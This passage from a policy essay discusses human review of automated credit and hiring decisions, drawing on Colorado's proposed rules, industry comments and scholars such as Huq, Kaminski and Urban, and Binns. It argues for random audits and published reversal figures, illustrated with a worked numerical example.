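In its *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, asks Colorado to let businesses deny human review of some high-volume decisions, such as refusals of credit cards or job applications, if the notice states the criteria behind the refusal. AFSA reports that one member expected to spend more than $200,000 to comply with the rules for employment decisions, although it makes only 10 to 15 such decisions a year. That is at least $13,000 per decision in the first year, but the figure is the member's own estimate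 and covers more than human review. If Colorado exempted high-volume decisions, it could require random audits instead, which would cost less than reviewing every request and show more about the system's accuracy.

### Publish the audit beside the requests

A lender should publish the number of automated decisions, requests and reversals, divided by channel and by group of applicants, with audit results next to them. Suppose it has two groups of refused applicants and its reviewers make no mistakes:

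| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Request rate | 10% | 4% |
| Reversal rate | 40% | 40% |
| Refusals reversed | 200 | 80 |
| Error rate in the audit | 8% | 12% |
| Estimated wrong refusals | 400 | 600 |
| Share of wrong refusals corrected | 50% | 13% |

The algorithm misjudges members of Group B more often, and the lender corrects far fewer of those mistakes. This is easy to miss because the reversal rates are identical and Group B's low request rate might suggest that its members are content. To distinguish error rates of 8% and 12% with reasonable confidence, the lender would need to audit about 1,000 refusals in each group. With 400 in each, the difference could still be chance. For very small groups, the lender should combine several years of data or withhold the figures to protect people's privacy.

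Waiting times belong in the same report. The White House blueprint recommended publishing the mean wait for each type of request and the longest waits, because an average can hide a few people who waited for months. It also recommended reporting the number of repeated requests, which could show that people were not getting a proper answer the first time. But it did not propose a random audit to cover people who never made a request.

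The ICO's draft guidance asks organisations to record how a person reviewed each decision and to monitor the outcomes, but it doesn't ask them to publish the results. Colorado's August draft requires a detailed record of each human review, including its timing, the available evidence and the reviewer's decision. Businesses could use these records to calculate reversal rates and waiting times, but the section on human review doesn't require businesses to publish those figures. EPIC, Consumer Federation of America, and Fairplay asked Colorado for public, quantitative reports from chatbot companies because they distrust the figures those companies choose to release. The same reasoning applies to lenders that report only their own reversal rates.

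Publishing the figures could tempt organisations to manipulate them, for instance by settling strong complaints before logging them as requests. They gain much less from this if an outside auditor picks the sample and publishes the error rate.

### Is a right to a human the right remedy?

Scholars disagree about whether the law should give people a right to a human decision. Huq considers several justifications, including greater accuracy, a person's interest in taking part in the decision, and the wider effects on society, and finds that none supports a general right. Where machines are suited to a decision, he tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the system should not rely on flawed training data and should meet common industry standards of performance. He would not extend this right to decisions that involve ethical judgment or for which there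 is too little past data.

This remedy can help people who never ask for a review, so they don't have to risk stigma to benefit. Suppose an audit leads the lender to repair a fault that causes half of its 1,000 wrong refusals. The repair helps 500 people, while review on request corrects only 270 of the original 1,000 refusals. If the lender does both, and people ask for reviews at the same rate as before, it helps 635. Huq adds that people claiming welfare may find an algorithm less humiliating than a person.

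A system that is accurate on average can still make a terrible mistake about somebody. Huq recounts how an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, who lost out on federal housing assistance as a result. The error was discovered only when one person took the trouble to look. Enforcement could also bring back the selection problem, because if people have to sue over a badly calibrated system, most of those it harms probably won't. However, a single successful case could force a repair that helps them all.

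Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that individuals should have a right to contest AI decisions, in addition to regulation of the systems themselves. They base this right on due process, the principle that people should get a fair procedure when someone makes an important decision about them. The procedure for contesting a decision can follow precise rules or flexible standards, and the law can also give people substantive rights to rely on when they contest it.

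A right to contest brings in facts that an auditor might never find, such as how long a severance payment has to last. But it directly helps only those who use it, and they have to tell the organisation it made a mistake, which may annoy the reviewer. Precise rules could reduce both problems, since a short form and a fixed deadline demand less confidence from the applicant and leave less to the reviewer's mood. People also need reasons they can dispute. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, which summarises graduate student Kerry Thornhill's comment to Colorado, gives the example of a job applicant whose record shows four months of relevant experience when the employer requires twelve. She can check whether four months is correct only if the employer tells her that figure, rather than just citing "employment information".

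Reuben Binns, who co-wrote the ICO post on automated decisions mentioned earlier, defends human judgment for a different reason in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022). He argues that individual justice means assessing each case on its own merits, without generalising from other cases, and that only a human can do this. He accepts that individual justice can conflict with other aims, such as consistency. If people are owed this kind of justice, it is hard to see why only those with the time and confidence to request a review should get it. His argument therefore fits a ban on fully automated decisions better than it fits review on request. Having a human review all 10,000 of the lender's refusals would cost about $1.5 million at $150 each, compared with $60,000 for the audit.

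In *The Right to Be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue that before applying such a rule to someone it could harm, a decision-maker should consider whether that person is an exception. The more serious the possible harm, the more certain the decision-maker should be that the rule fits. The person doesn't have to ask for this consideration, so no one can hold a request against them.

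A lender could do this by escalating refusals of people whose circumstances were rare in its training data. The man living on severance pay might then reach a loan officer without writing a letter. But this works only if the lender recognises the exceptions, so it would need to audit a random sample of the refusals it didn't escalate to find out how many it had missed. Escalation can also bring unusual people under suspicion, as it did in the Dutch childcare benefit scandal.
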